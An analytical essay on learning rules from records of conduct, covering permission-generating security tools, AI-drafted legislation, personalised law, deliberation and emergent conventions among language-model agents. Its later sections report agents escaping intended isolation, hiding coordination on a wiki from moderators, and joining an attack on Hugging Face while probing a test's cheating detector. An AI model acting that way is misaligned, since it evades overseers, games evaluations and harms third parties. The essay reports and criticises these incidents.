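1. A program called certwatch tries to write to a directory named "cache". SELinux refuses and logs the attempt.
2. The administrator runs audit2allow to find out why. It reports that no rule allows this access.
3. A second command prints the missing rule: `allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`
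4. A third command packages the rule so that SELinux can load it.
5. The administrator installs the package, and from then on SELinux lets certwatch write.

The new rule is a lot broader than the event that led to it:

| | In the log | In the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | certwatch, with the label certwatch_t | any program running with the label certwatch_t |
| Action | write | write |
| Where | one directory, "cache", with the label var_t | every directory with the label var_t |
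| When | one moment in November 2008 | always |

This matters because unrelated directories can share a label. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* notes that /srv, where an administrator might keep a website, also has the label var_t. SELinux would now let certwatch write there too, although the log contains no evidence that it needs to. Red Hat warns that rules made this way may allow more access than a program requires, and tells readers not to use the example on a working system.

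In the terms used for DDNR, audit2allow can weaken a set of rules but can't strengthen it. An administrator who runs it after every refusal will steadily loosen security. In the tool's manual page, *audit2allow*, Srivastava and Walsh (2010) advise that restructuring the labels is often better than accepting "the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends.

The tool can also generate a rule that keeps blocking the action but stops logging it. Srivastava and Walsh suggest this for refusals that don't harm the program, and it keeps the log readable. However, anyone who later uses the log to revise the rules won't see that the program keeps trying the action.

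### Turning past activity into a permission

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, offers a tool that mostly works in the other direction. While building a new application, developers tend to give it broad permissions because they don't yet know what it will need. Later they want to cut these back to the minimum it needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege.

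In the procedure described in AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator chooses a role, which is the identity an application uses when it asks for access, and a period of up to 90 days. The tool reads the log of what the role did in that period and drafts a policy with the permissions the role used. For some services it can list individual actions, but for others it can identify only the service used. The administrator edits the draft, attaches it to the role and can then remove the old, broader policy.

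AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer makes it easier to implement least privilege permissions* illustrates this with a fictional developer who is about to launch an online shop. She has tested the application over the past 15 days, so she has IAM Access Analyzer review its activity from that period. The tool finds that the application used a message queue but doesn't identify the actions. The developer knows that the application needs to send and receive messages, so she adds both permissions by hand. She also narrows another permission to the one virtual machine that the application uses.

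The draft was only usable because Sofía already knew things that weren't in it.

### What goes wrong

Both tools can leave out rare but legitimate actions. If Sofía's shop runs a stocktaking job on one day each year, a randomly chosen 90-day period has about a 75% chance of missing it, and a 15-day period has about a 96% chance. If the period misses the job, the new policy will block it the next time it runs. AWS advises administrators to choose the shortest period they can so that the tool finishes sooner, but a shorter period is more likely to miss rare actions. Some actions will be missing however long the period is. For example, the log doesn't track the action of passing a role to a service, so the generated policy never includes it.

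The opposite error is to permit something that should never have happened. Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's role during those 15 days and uses it to create a hidden user account. The tool drafts a policy from whatever the role did, so the draft may well include permission to create accounts. AWS notes that the tool also reviews denied actions, so Sofía can't assume that the old rules allowed every action the tool reviewed.

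This danger is greater for audit2allow, because its input consists entirely of actions that SELinux blocked. Some are ordinary actions that the rule writers forgot to allow. Others may be attacks that SELinux correctly blocked, and the tool would generate rules allowing those too. Srivastava and Walsh therefore tell administrators to check that the operations they permit don't "pose a security threat".

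A longer log reduces the first kind of error because it's more likely to contain the stocktaking job, but it's also more likely to contain an intruder's actions. People are much more likely to notice the first kind of error than the second. When the stocktaking fails, somebody will complain and an administrator can fix the policy that afternoon. An unnecessary permission to create accounts breaks nothing, so it may remain until someone misuses it. An organisation that corrects its rules only in response to complaints will therefore tend to accumulate permissions that are too broad.

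Unlike DDNR, neither tool receives records labelled good or bad. Both treat every entry in the log as a reason to permit the action, whether or not any harm followed. Their makers built in the objective by designing AWS's tool to treat what a program did as what it needs to do, and audit2allow to treat a refusal as a gap in the rules. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for software that its owner wrote and trusts, but collecting more logs would not test them.

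Red Hat now advises against using audit2allow as the first response to a refusal. Administrators should first check whether a file has the wrong label, and then whether they have changed the program's settings without configuring SELinux to match. In those cases the rule may be fine and something else needs fixing. The older Red Hat guide recommends posting generated rules to a public mailing list for review. This is a modest form of deliberation, because people who know the system can object and give reasons before anyone relies on the rule.

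This review is optional, though. The manual's examples include a step for reviewing the generated rules and customising them "as desired", but an administrator can generate and install a rule with a couple of commands, and could put those commands in a script that runs every night. That would move the same tool from the second degree of handover to the fourth.

### AI that drafts laws from other texts

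Legislators' staff now use language models to write bills, but these drafts aren't learned from compliance data. A model asked for a bill on delivery robots might propose a two-second stop at crossings because other cities' ordinances contain a similar rule. Unless someone supplies the crossing records, the model has no information about which local robots stop or what happens when they don't.

*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the use of AI to draft bills in the US House of Representatives. Four congressional staffers said the practice was becoming routine there. The bills go to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into workable legal text. Someone who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers take longer to fix an AI draft than to write the bill themselves.

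That is one anonymous person's judgement, but the office has little time to spare. In the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. The office has 59% more lawyers than it had in the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but 58% of them have served for less than ten years. These figures mostly reflect a workload that existed before AI drafting became routine, so they don't measure how much work AI has added. They do suggest that drafts that take little effort to produce could overwhelm the people who check them. A program that proposed amendments every day would carry the same risk.

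Other governments use AI to tidy up existing rules. Deloitte's *future of regulation* describes a pilot in Virginia that scans statutes, regulations and official guidance for contradictions and redundant passages. When a rule changes, the related forms and checklists can update automatically. Such a program could find two laws that contradict each other, but it couldn't determine from the texts alone which one people obey or which one does more good.

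California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. The proposal wouldn't ban AI drafting outright, and Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. It is therefore narrower than the title of NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) suggests. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses of the legislature and then voter approval.

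Krell didn't explain how anyone would determine that AI had made the decision. At the fourth degree this would be fairly easy, since no person approves the rule. It's much harder when a legislator votes for a draft, because the vote looks the same whether they studied the text or never read it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a law against using AI would need to be precise about what it forbids and for whom.

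Legislators also relied on other people's drafts long before language models existed. Their staff write much of the text, and lobbyists sometimes supply whole bills that legislators adopt with few changes. Krell's amendment would threaten only bills written by chatbots, although a legislator who votes for a lobbyist's bill without reading it has arguably decided no more than one who votes for a chatbot's bill without reading it.

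## What could learned norms do better than rules made by people?

Coglianese, who defends laws tailored to each individual, argues that such laws only have to be better than "the imperfect rule-based system in place today". That is a fair test for learned norms too. The system they would replace includes legislators who vote for lobbyists' bills without reading them, although human rule-making varies a lot and some of it is much better than that.

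### Knowledge that no legislature holds

The oldest argument for rules that nobody designed is about knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), argued that people followed and enforced rules long before anyone thought of making them. On this account, many practices began by accident, or for reasons that people later forgot, and survived because groups that followed them did better than groups that didn't. Even lawgivers such as Hammurabi were, in this view, mostly writing down what they believed was already law.

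Hayek thought rules that nobody designed could work better than designed ones because each person in a large society knows only a small fraction of the facts it depends on. A merchant knows which ports are slow in winter, and a farmer knows which field floods. A custom can adapt to thousands of such facts even though nobody knows them all. Hayek used the term "synoptic delusion" for the belief that a planner could know them all.

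Suppose several firms' delivery robots wait longer at one corner at about half past three, because each firm adjusted its software after some near misses. The near misses happened because pupils leave a school through a side gate there at that time. Nobody at city hall knows about the gate, but a program could find the pattern in the logs and propose a longer wait at that hour. A council would learn of the problem only if somebody noticed it, described it and came to a meeting. Much practical knowledge never reaches a council this way, and I expect records of conduct to help most with such knowledge.

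Hayek's argument supports learned norms less than it first seems to. The rules he admired came from many people pursuing their own aims in competing groups. If one port had a bad custom, merchants could go to another. A program that rewrites the crossing rules for a whole city leaves no rival rules for comparison, and it selects rules by a single objective. If that objective doesn't count blocked pavements, a rule that causes them can survive indefinitely.

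Hayek also distinguished rules that evolve, which help people with different goals predict one another's conduct, from commands that a ruler gives to achieve a particular result. A speed limit that a program selects because it cuts emissions looks more like a command. A city could get closer to Hayek's process by letting districts keep different rules and copy each other's, but if a program did the copying, someone would still have to define what counts as success.

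Hayek also didn't think that grown law was always good. He described the development of law through court cases as "a sort of one-way street", because judges can't easily reverse a bad line of decisions without disappointing people who relied on it, so legislation has to correct it. Barry (1982) questions whether Hayek's general rules of just conduct emerge by themselves or need some deliberate design.

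Computers might also help the common law, which judges develop case by case, without writing any of it. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that better legal search and prediction will favour this kind of law. It has always been harder to look up than a statute, and computers reduce that disadvantage.

### Two drivers leave a party

The newer argument is about precision. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", from standards, such as "drive reasonably". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it.

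*The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) uses the example of drink-driving, which shows the drawbacks of both learned norms and rules made by people. In a hypothetical case, two drivers are leaving a party. Anna passed her driving test last month, and a blood alcohol level of 0.04% has slowed her reactions badly. Ben has driven for twenty years, and at 0.06% he drives almost as well as he does sober.

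A police officer with a breathalyser can check either driver against a 0.05% alcohol limit in a minute, with little room for favouritism. But the limit allows Anna to drive and stops Ben, when it should do the opposite if its purpose is to keep dangerous drivers off the road.

A standard that prohibits driving when alcohol makes it "unduly dangerous" fits its purpose exactly, but Anna has to judge her own impairment after drinking, and the officer who stops her may be stricter with some drivers than with others. She may not find out whether she broke the law until a court decides months later.

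Now suppose each car compares its driver's steering and reactions with records from millions of journeys, then displays "do not drive" to Anna and "you may drive" to Ben. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, call each of these commands a micro-directive. They expect machines to translate the legislature's goals into a huge catalogue of simple commands and pick the right one for each person at each moment.

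| | Anna | Ben | When they find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: 0.05% limit | may drive | may not drive | before driving |
| Standard: not "unduly dangerous" | may not drive | may drive | often afterwards |
| Personalised instruction | may not drive | may drive | before driving |

A machine-generated instruction is as clear as a rule and fits the situation as well as a standard, so Casey and Niblett conclude that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. Early versions already exist, such as the smart traffic light. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), they compare a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clumsy rule. A smart traffic light takes account of the traffic and the weather, but the driver only has to look for red or green.

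Casey and Niblett see another advantage in having the government commit to a program's objective and method beforehand. Under a vague standard, an official can decide after the event that someone they dislike behaved unreasonably. Committing in advance makes that harder.

Endicott and Yeung oppose the general use of micro-directives but accept that one for drink-driving might be legitimate. Drink-driving is a favourable case, though, because nearly everyone agrees on what the law is for.

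### How dangerous is "unduly dangerous"?

Even here, the car can't produce its instruction from driving data alone. In another invented example, Ben's chance of crashing on the way home rises from 1 in 100,000 when he is sober to 1 in 80,000 tonight, and Anna's rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000.

If "unduly dangerous" means that alcohol at least doubles the risk, the car stops only Anna. If it means an increase of more than 10%, the car stops both. If it means any risk above 1 in 60,000, Ben may drive home after drinking, but Anna may not drive even when sober. Data from more journeys would improve the estimates of the four risks, but wouldn't show which definition to use.

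Casey and Niblett's later essay is mainly about this problem. A legislature can set a limit of 55 miles per hour without saying whether it wants fewer accidents, less pollution or smoother traffic. It may not even have a goal. A program needs a goal, with a weight for each thing that matters. If its only goal were to minimise accidents, it would set the speed limit at zero.

Having to state the objective could be an improvement, because residents can argue about a published weight for pollution more easily than about an unexplained limit of 55. But people sometimes agree on a rule only because it leaves its purpose open. Casey and Niblett expect personalised law to make little progress where people disagree about the purpose, as with criminal sentencing. Some want sentences to deter crime and others want them to give offenders what they deserve, and these aims make different facts relevant.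 Eidenmueller (2021), in *Why Personalized Law?*, objects that personalised law rests on welfarism, the view that only people's wellbeing matters in judging a law. Someone who thinks a thief deserves punishment whether or not it does any good rejects that view, so finding the right weights wouldn't satisfy them.

Casey and Niblett suggest training a program to predict what judges would have decided, so that lawmakers don't have to state an objective. Tax law, for instance, often depends on whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Lawmakers may struggle to say how much revenue, employment and fairness should each count, but courts have already decided many such cases.

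A program trained to predict judges' decisions replaces the missing objective with "decide as past judges did". It can make decisions more consistent, but it also preserves any bias that most of those judges shared. It can't respond if the purpose of the law changes, and it works badly where there are few past cases. If it replaces the judges, there may be no new rulings for it to learn from. It is also unclear how to use its predictions. If 60% of judges would find a defendant liable, the program could order full damages every time, which removes the defendant's 40% chance of winning. Or it could order 60% of the damages, which hardly any judge would have done.

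### Conduct instead of opinion

Some of the best evidence for letting programs learn from outcomes comes from bail decisions, where a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released and can easily be wrong. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Crime, which in the main analysis meant failing to return to court, would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. The program could instead have reduced the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

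These are large gains over experienced professionals, and Casey and Niblett point out that the program could also reduce racial disparities. But the gains were simulated, and the judges may have been pursuing other aims, such as keeping a parent with their children. There was also no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers worked around this by using differences in leniency between judges. Those differences would disappear if one program replaced all the judges, so Casey and Niblett suggest that the program might have to make some decisions at random to keep learning.

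Records of conduct could also help find rules that do nothing, such as a give-way sign that drivers can ignore without colliding more often. Councils could look for such rules now, but a program could check every sign every week. Public meetings are poor at finding them, because residents can be sure that a sign saves lives without having seen what happens when drivers ignore it.

The other practical argument for learned norms is speed. *Workplace Safety and Health* (US Government Accountability Office, 2012) found that 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. If a company updated its software agents every week, it would release more than 360 versions in seven years, and the finished rule might address behaviour that no current version shows.

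Slow procedures also leave old rules in force. Most of OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from the early 1970s, and the agency says many are outdated. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds at once. A federal court struck down the new limits in 1992, largely because OSHA hadn't shown for each chemical that the old level posed a significant risk and that the new one was feasible.

A program might have assembled that evidence much faster. But part of the delay came from a duty to give reasons, which employers and unions could challenge in court. A program that skipped this step would save time by removing a protection. Speed also depends on how soon the harm appears. A robot collision appears in the log at once, but a solvent may cause cancer twenty years after exposure, and revising the rules weekly would do little to prevent that.

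Lobbying can also influence rules made by people. When American agencies propose a rule, they usually have to invite public comments before adopting it. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that businesses asked for, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. The businesses may have been right, since some of their comments may have contained better technical information, but the process still doesn't seem like an even-handed exchange of reasons.

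A program that learns only from traces would not use the comments, so businesses would have good reason to lobby whoever sets its objective, or to supply the program themselves. Casey and Niblett give the example of copyright owners, whose software may prioritize catching infringement over allowing lawful uses. One setting in such a program could affect millions of decisions, so it might be worth more to a lobbyist than a clause in a statute.

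### What happens when people deliberate properly

Comment procedures and party-line votes are weak examples of deliberation. Some researchers and governments have organised it much more carefully and measured the results.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public on an issue and then invite them to discuss it for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree. They then retake the survey.

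Texas electricity companies ran eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. Fishkin (2009) reports in *When the People Speak* that the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight polls. Participants were deciding how much cleaner power was worth to them, which is the kind of value judgment a program has to be given. Their past electricity use couldn't have shown this, especially if nobody had offered them the choice.

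In a later experiment, in 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without taking part. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For instance, 79% of Republican participants initially supported making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally, and 40% did after the discussions.

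The control group makes it unlikely that the news that week caused such changes. But a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, and whoever writes the briefing materials can influence the result. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether laws based on them would have worked.

Citizens' assemblies go further and recommend laws. Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair discussed abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. At the end, 64% of the members who voted on the question favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly had evidently stayed in touch with public opinion, although the similar percentages don't show how many voters it persuaded.

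In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one. In a referendum the following year, 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

These assemblies can challenge the objective itself, but they are a poor way to choose how many seconds a robot should wait at each kerb, and few people would give up five weekends to do it. A single rule could therefore use an assembly to choose the weights and a program to do the weekly calculation. In most countries, though, neither has replaced the ordinary legislature, and results from a well-funded assembly may not carry over to a tired council meeting on a weeknight.

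### What gets lost when a program applies a standard

Shiffrin (2010) argues that the vagueness of standards, which Casey and Niblett count as a drawback, is often a virtue, because a standard makes citizens think about what they owe one another. A driver who has to drive reasonably past a school must look for children and decide how much care they deserve, which she would not have to do if the car displayed a speed for her to obey.

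Vagueness may also have a more practical use. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that when a state fails to enforce a clear rule, people can tell that it lacks the capacity and may start breaking the rule. When it doesn't enforce a vague standard, they can't be sure whether it was unable to act or thought that nobody had broken the law, so they may keep complying. Exact instructions could remove that uncertainty.

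Endicott and Yeung's main objection is that widespread micro-directives would replace law with management. For example, a program might predict from someone's online behaviour how competently they would vote, and it might do this more accurately than a rule that admits everyone at 18. Endicott and Yeung think that using the program to decide who can vote would be a mistake however accurate it was, because people should get the vote as members of the community. Whether better results can ever give a rule authority is a separate question.

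In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) examines how engineers' attempts to automate a legal standard might change it. American negligence law requires people to take as much care as a reasonably prudent person would. Lawyers disagree about what this means, and Sheppard expects supporters of automation to be tempted by whichever reading is easiest to code, such as one that equates reasonable care with average conduct.

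Suppose a delivery robot without a warning bell hits a blind pedestrian, and 80% of robot operators don't fit bells. If "reasonable care" means average care, the operator was careful enough. But some courts have used a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a bell costs $30 a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $50,000 injury, it prevents $50 of expected harm a year, so the operator was negligent under the formula. On a moral reading, a jury might ask what robot operators owe to people who can't see the robots, and the price of the bell might matter much less.

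The same records support opposite verdicts, so whoever decides how to interpret them largely decides the case. An engineer might use average conduct as the standard simply because the data were already in the log. The public might then accept this test because it is easier to apply, without noticing that the law had changed.

Sheppard expects this temptation to weaken as technology makes the harder readings easier to automate. That has already begun, since language models can now apply a test written in ordinary language to a description of the facts. This ability also weakens the prediction in Pasquale (2019), *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail because code is meant to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language.

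In a negligence trial, ordinary people often sit on the jury and argue about how much care the defendant should have taken. Few people will ever join a citizens' assembly or take part in a deliberative poll, but jury service gives some of them a direct say in how a legal standard applies. Under every reading, they would lose that say if a program replaced the jury, even if it predicted the verdict perfectly.

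## What norms do AI agents form among themselves?

Groups of AI agents can agree on norms without a judge, a legislator or much argument, mostly by repeating whatever worked last time. If a program derives rules from these agents' logs, its data will include those norms, so it matters how they form and whom they benefit.

### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game in groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. They repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt didn't mention a group, and no agent got extra points if the whole group agreed.

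At first, several letters were about equally popular. Then one became more common, and soon every agent was using it. Groups running three of the four models agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, while those running Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had just matched (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). A letter that is slightly more common gets more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still, without any agent needing information about the whole group.

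### A preference that no single agent has

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M rather than Q. If chance alone decided the winner, each would win about half the time. Yet agents with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 choices, which is close enough to even that chance could explain the gap.

The bias came from how the model reacted to particular histories. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased model would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but this one did so only 45% of the time. Differences like this had already raised M to 56% of choices by an agent's third encounter, and matches between agents then raised that share further.

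The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Single agents running four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen or Phi converged on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama converged on "his". Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

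Larger groups were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Running 10,000 language models would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

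Testing a single agent therefore can't show which convention a thousand copies of it will adopt. A log from those thousand agents might be perfectly consistent, but that would be evidence of how the model reacts to its own history, and wouldn't make the chosen word better than the other.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched.

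| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 in 48 | 1 in 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 in 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 in 24 | 5 in 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 in 24 | 11 in 24 |

In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are rough because they come from three runs each, compared with ten for the other models. Still, the range is so wide that no single percentage could serve as a safe limit for all models.

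An agreement can also outlast the pressure that created it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions on each of 100 topics, from immigration to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of everybody else's current opinions and picked one for itself. Across nine models, the chance that it picked opinion A closely followed one formula:

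chance of A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards A. The tanh function always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the result is a valid probability.

In an invented example, β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent would choose A 69% of the time. But if 90% of the group holds B, then m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who hold A, so A's share shrinks and the group stays with B, even though its members lean towards A. If h were 0.4, the agent would choose A 17% of the time, and A's share would grow until most of the group held it.

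De Marzo and colleagues found that groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the topics, and groups running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on about 30%. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50. The group adopted their opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The researchers call the stuck groups "misaligned", but they mean only that a group ended up opposite to its usual leaning, which is harmless if the topic is cats and dogs. The agents also only stated opinions. A program that learns from logs would have a problem, because a log begun after the 35 agents had left would record the unanimous agreement without its cause.

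### Conventions in the 2026 incidents

Researchers designed all of these games, but in 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for other purposes developed conventions in places nobody had set aside for them.

Fortune (2026) reported that for about two months, agents had left messages for one another on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that hardly anyone still used. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the messages. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), the agents made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, on a site that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. Some of the conventions they adopted made their pages harder for a moderator to remove.

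The other incident happened in July, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They used labels such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared infrastructure without interfering with each other. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, although nobody had put it in charge. The conventions didn't always work, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

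Simon, who previously studied how people communicate in disasters, compares these labels to the hashtags that crowds settle on when normal channels fail. The agents' conventions spread by imitation, and sometimes agents invented the same one independently. But Simon cautions that researchers still need to analyze systematically how much agents comply, how stable that compliance is, and how agents respond to violations. The records therefore show that some agents proposed conventions and others adopted them, but not that the group enforced them.

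A few incidents hint at enforcement. At least once, an agent used the veto convention to stop another agent's plan. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments sometimes pressured them, and one message asked its recipient to "please honor commit". This looks like one agent holding another to a promise, which is close to what Hart meant by a critical attitude towards people who break a rule. However, a model trained on human writing could produce that phrase even if no agent was ever penalized for refusing.

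The evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI still holds most of the July transcripts, and the investigators warned that their automated tools might have overstated how well the agents coordinated. In September, Fortune (2026) reported agent activity on 12 more websites, some of it before the period the first wiki report covered and some after.

### Copying or correcting?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm, none of which requires the agents to think like people:

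1. The agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. The agents keep it that way by rewarding conformity or penalising deviation. To check this, researchers remove the agents' ability to affect anything the others act as if they care about. If the behaviour stops, the agents were maintaining it. If it continues, researchers have to find out whether the same group maintained it earlier.
3. Another group in similar conditions could settle on something different, as countries settled on different sides of the road.

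The second test separates correcting from copying. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model a question it could answer correctly by itself, along with a list of answers from other "participants", all of them the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer. This was copying, because the participants were only lines of text and couldn't react to anything the model did.

Learning algorithms came much closer to correcting one another when Calvano and colleagues had them set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices. Deviating cost the deviator money, and the price they settled on varied with each group's history, so their pricing seems to meet all three tests for a norm.

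The naming game also produces a norm by these tests, since both players lose points for a mismatch. It passes the third test only weakly, because groups so often choose the same letter, and it fails that test in Flint's largest groups. The penalty for a mismatch comes from the researchers' scoring system. No agent decides to punish another or criticises it for playing the wrong letter, so the game is much better evidence of coordination than of enforcement.

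The third test seems too strict for a program meant to identify norms. If every group of agents banned attacks on its members and punished any agent that broke the ban, the ban would fail the test because no group had settled on anything else, but it would still be a norm in the ordinary sense. The second test is the important one for deciding whether a log contains norms or only habits.

Researchers could apply it to real incidents by replaying logs from deployed systems with some of the channels between agents cut. Suppose they restarted the July agents from a saved point and added one that ignored HOLD messages. The other agents could refuse to help it in one version of the replay but not in the other. If agents respected HOLD equally well in both versions, they were probably copying each other, or each had its own reasons to avoid a clash. If they respected HOLD less when nobody could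 refuse help, the threat of refusal was probably helping to maintain the convention.

Researchers would have to measure what the agents did next, because a language model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again. Outsiders can't currently run this replay. Simon reports that OpenAI has deactivated the main model involved and that the richest data remain sealed. The Nightingale Collective's reconstruction of the wiki is public, so researchers could at least count how often agents there followed their own conventions.

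### People outside the agreement

Even a norm that agents enforce among themselves may be bad for everyone else. The pricing algorithms, the clearest case of enforcement here, enforced higher prices for customers. Enforcement can also protect bad conduct inside a group. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami let language-model agents punish both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. In two of the ten runs where the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

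In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. The scorer made no such check. The agents' near-unanimity didn't make the attack acceptable to Hugging Face or their belief about the scorer correct.

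People's choices shaped these conventions, although no legislator wrote them. Ashery and colleagues chose to award points for matching letters. OpenAI chose the test and unintentionally gave many of the agents impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

People also have to decide which agreements count as harmful. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a program that monitors groups of agents for harmful patterns and intervenes by changing the agents' rewards or behaviour. In simulations, it reduced violations in 96% of the 324 settings tested, typically by about 12%. But its designers first have to list what counts as a violation, such as collusion or inequality above a certain level. If they left collusion and high prices off the list, the pricing algorithms could overcharge customers without the program recording a violation.

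## Does common conduct show what ought to be done?

The July agents joined the attack on Hugging Face almost unanimously, which was no reason to permit it. With conduct that looks harmless, it's easier to slip from what most people do to what they may do. Suppose the log for a quiet junction shows that 80% of drivers slow down at the stop sign without quite stopping. A program that takes common conduct as its guide might draft a rule that allows this. The argument behind the rule would be:

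1. Most drivers roll through this stop sign.
2. So drivers may roll through it.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would describe how things are for a while and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Arguments from common conduct have the same problem. The fact that most drivers speed doesn't imply that drivers may speed. It would if we added the premise "drivers may do whatever most drivers do", but that is itself a claim about what drivers may do, so counting more cars can't establish it. The premise also seems false, since it would permit speeding past a school if most drivers there did so.

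Philosophers have offered counterexamples to Hume's point as literally stated. Arthur Prior noted in 1960 that if tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid but useless as a source of rules, because any other "ought" could replace the one about New Zealanders. John Searle offered a more serious example in 1964. If Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", then Jones has made a promise, has taken on an obligation, and ought to pay. The usual reply is that this works only because people already treat promises as binding. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't apply to the junction, because drivers who slow down at a stop sign haven't promised anything.

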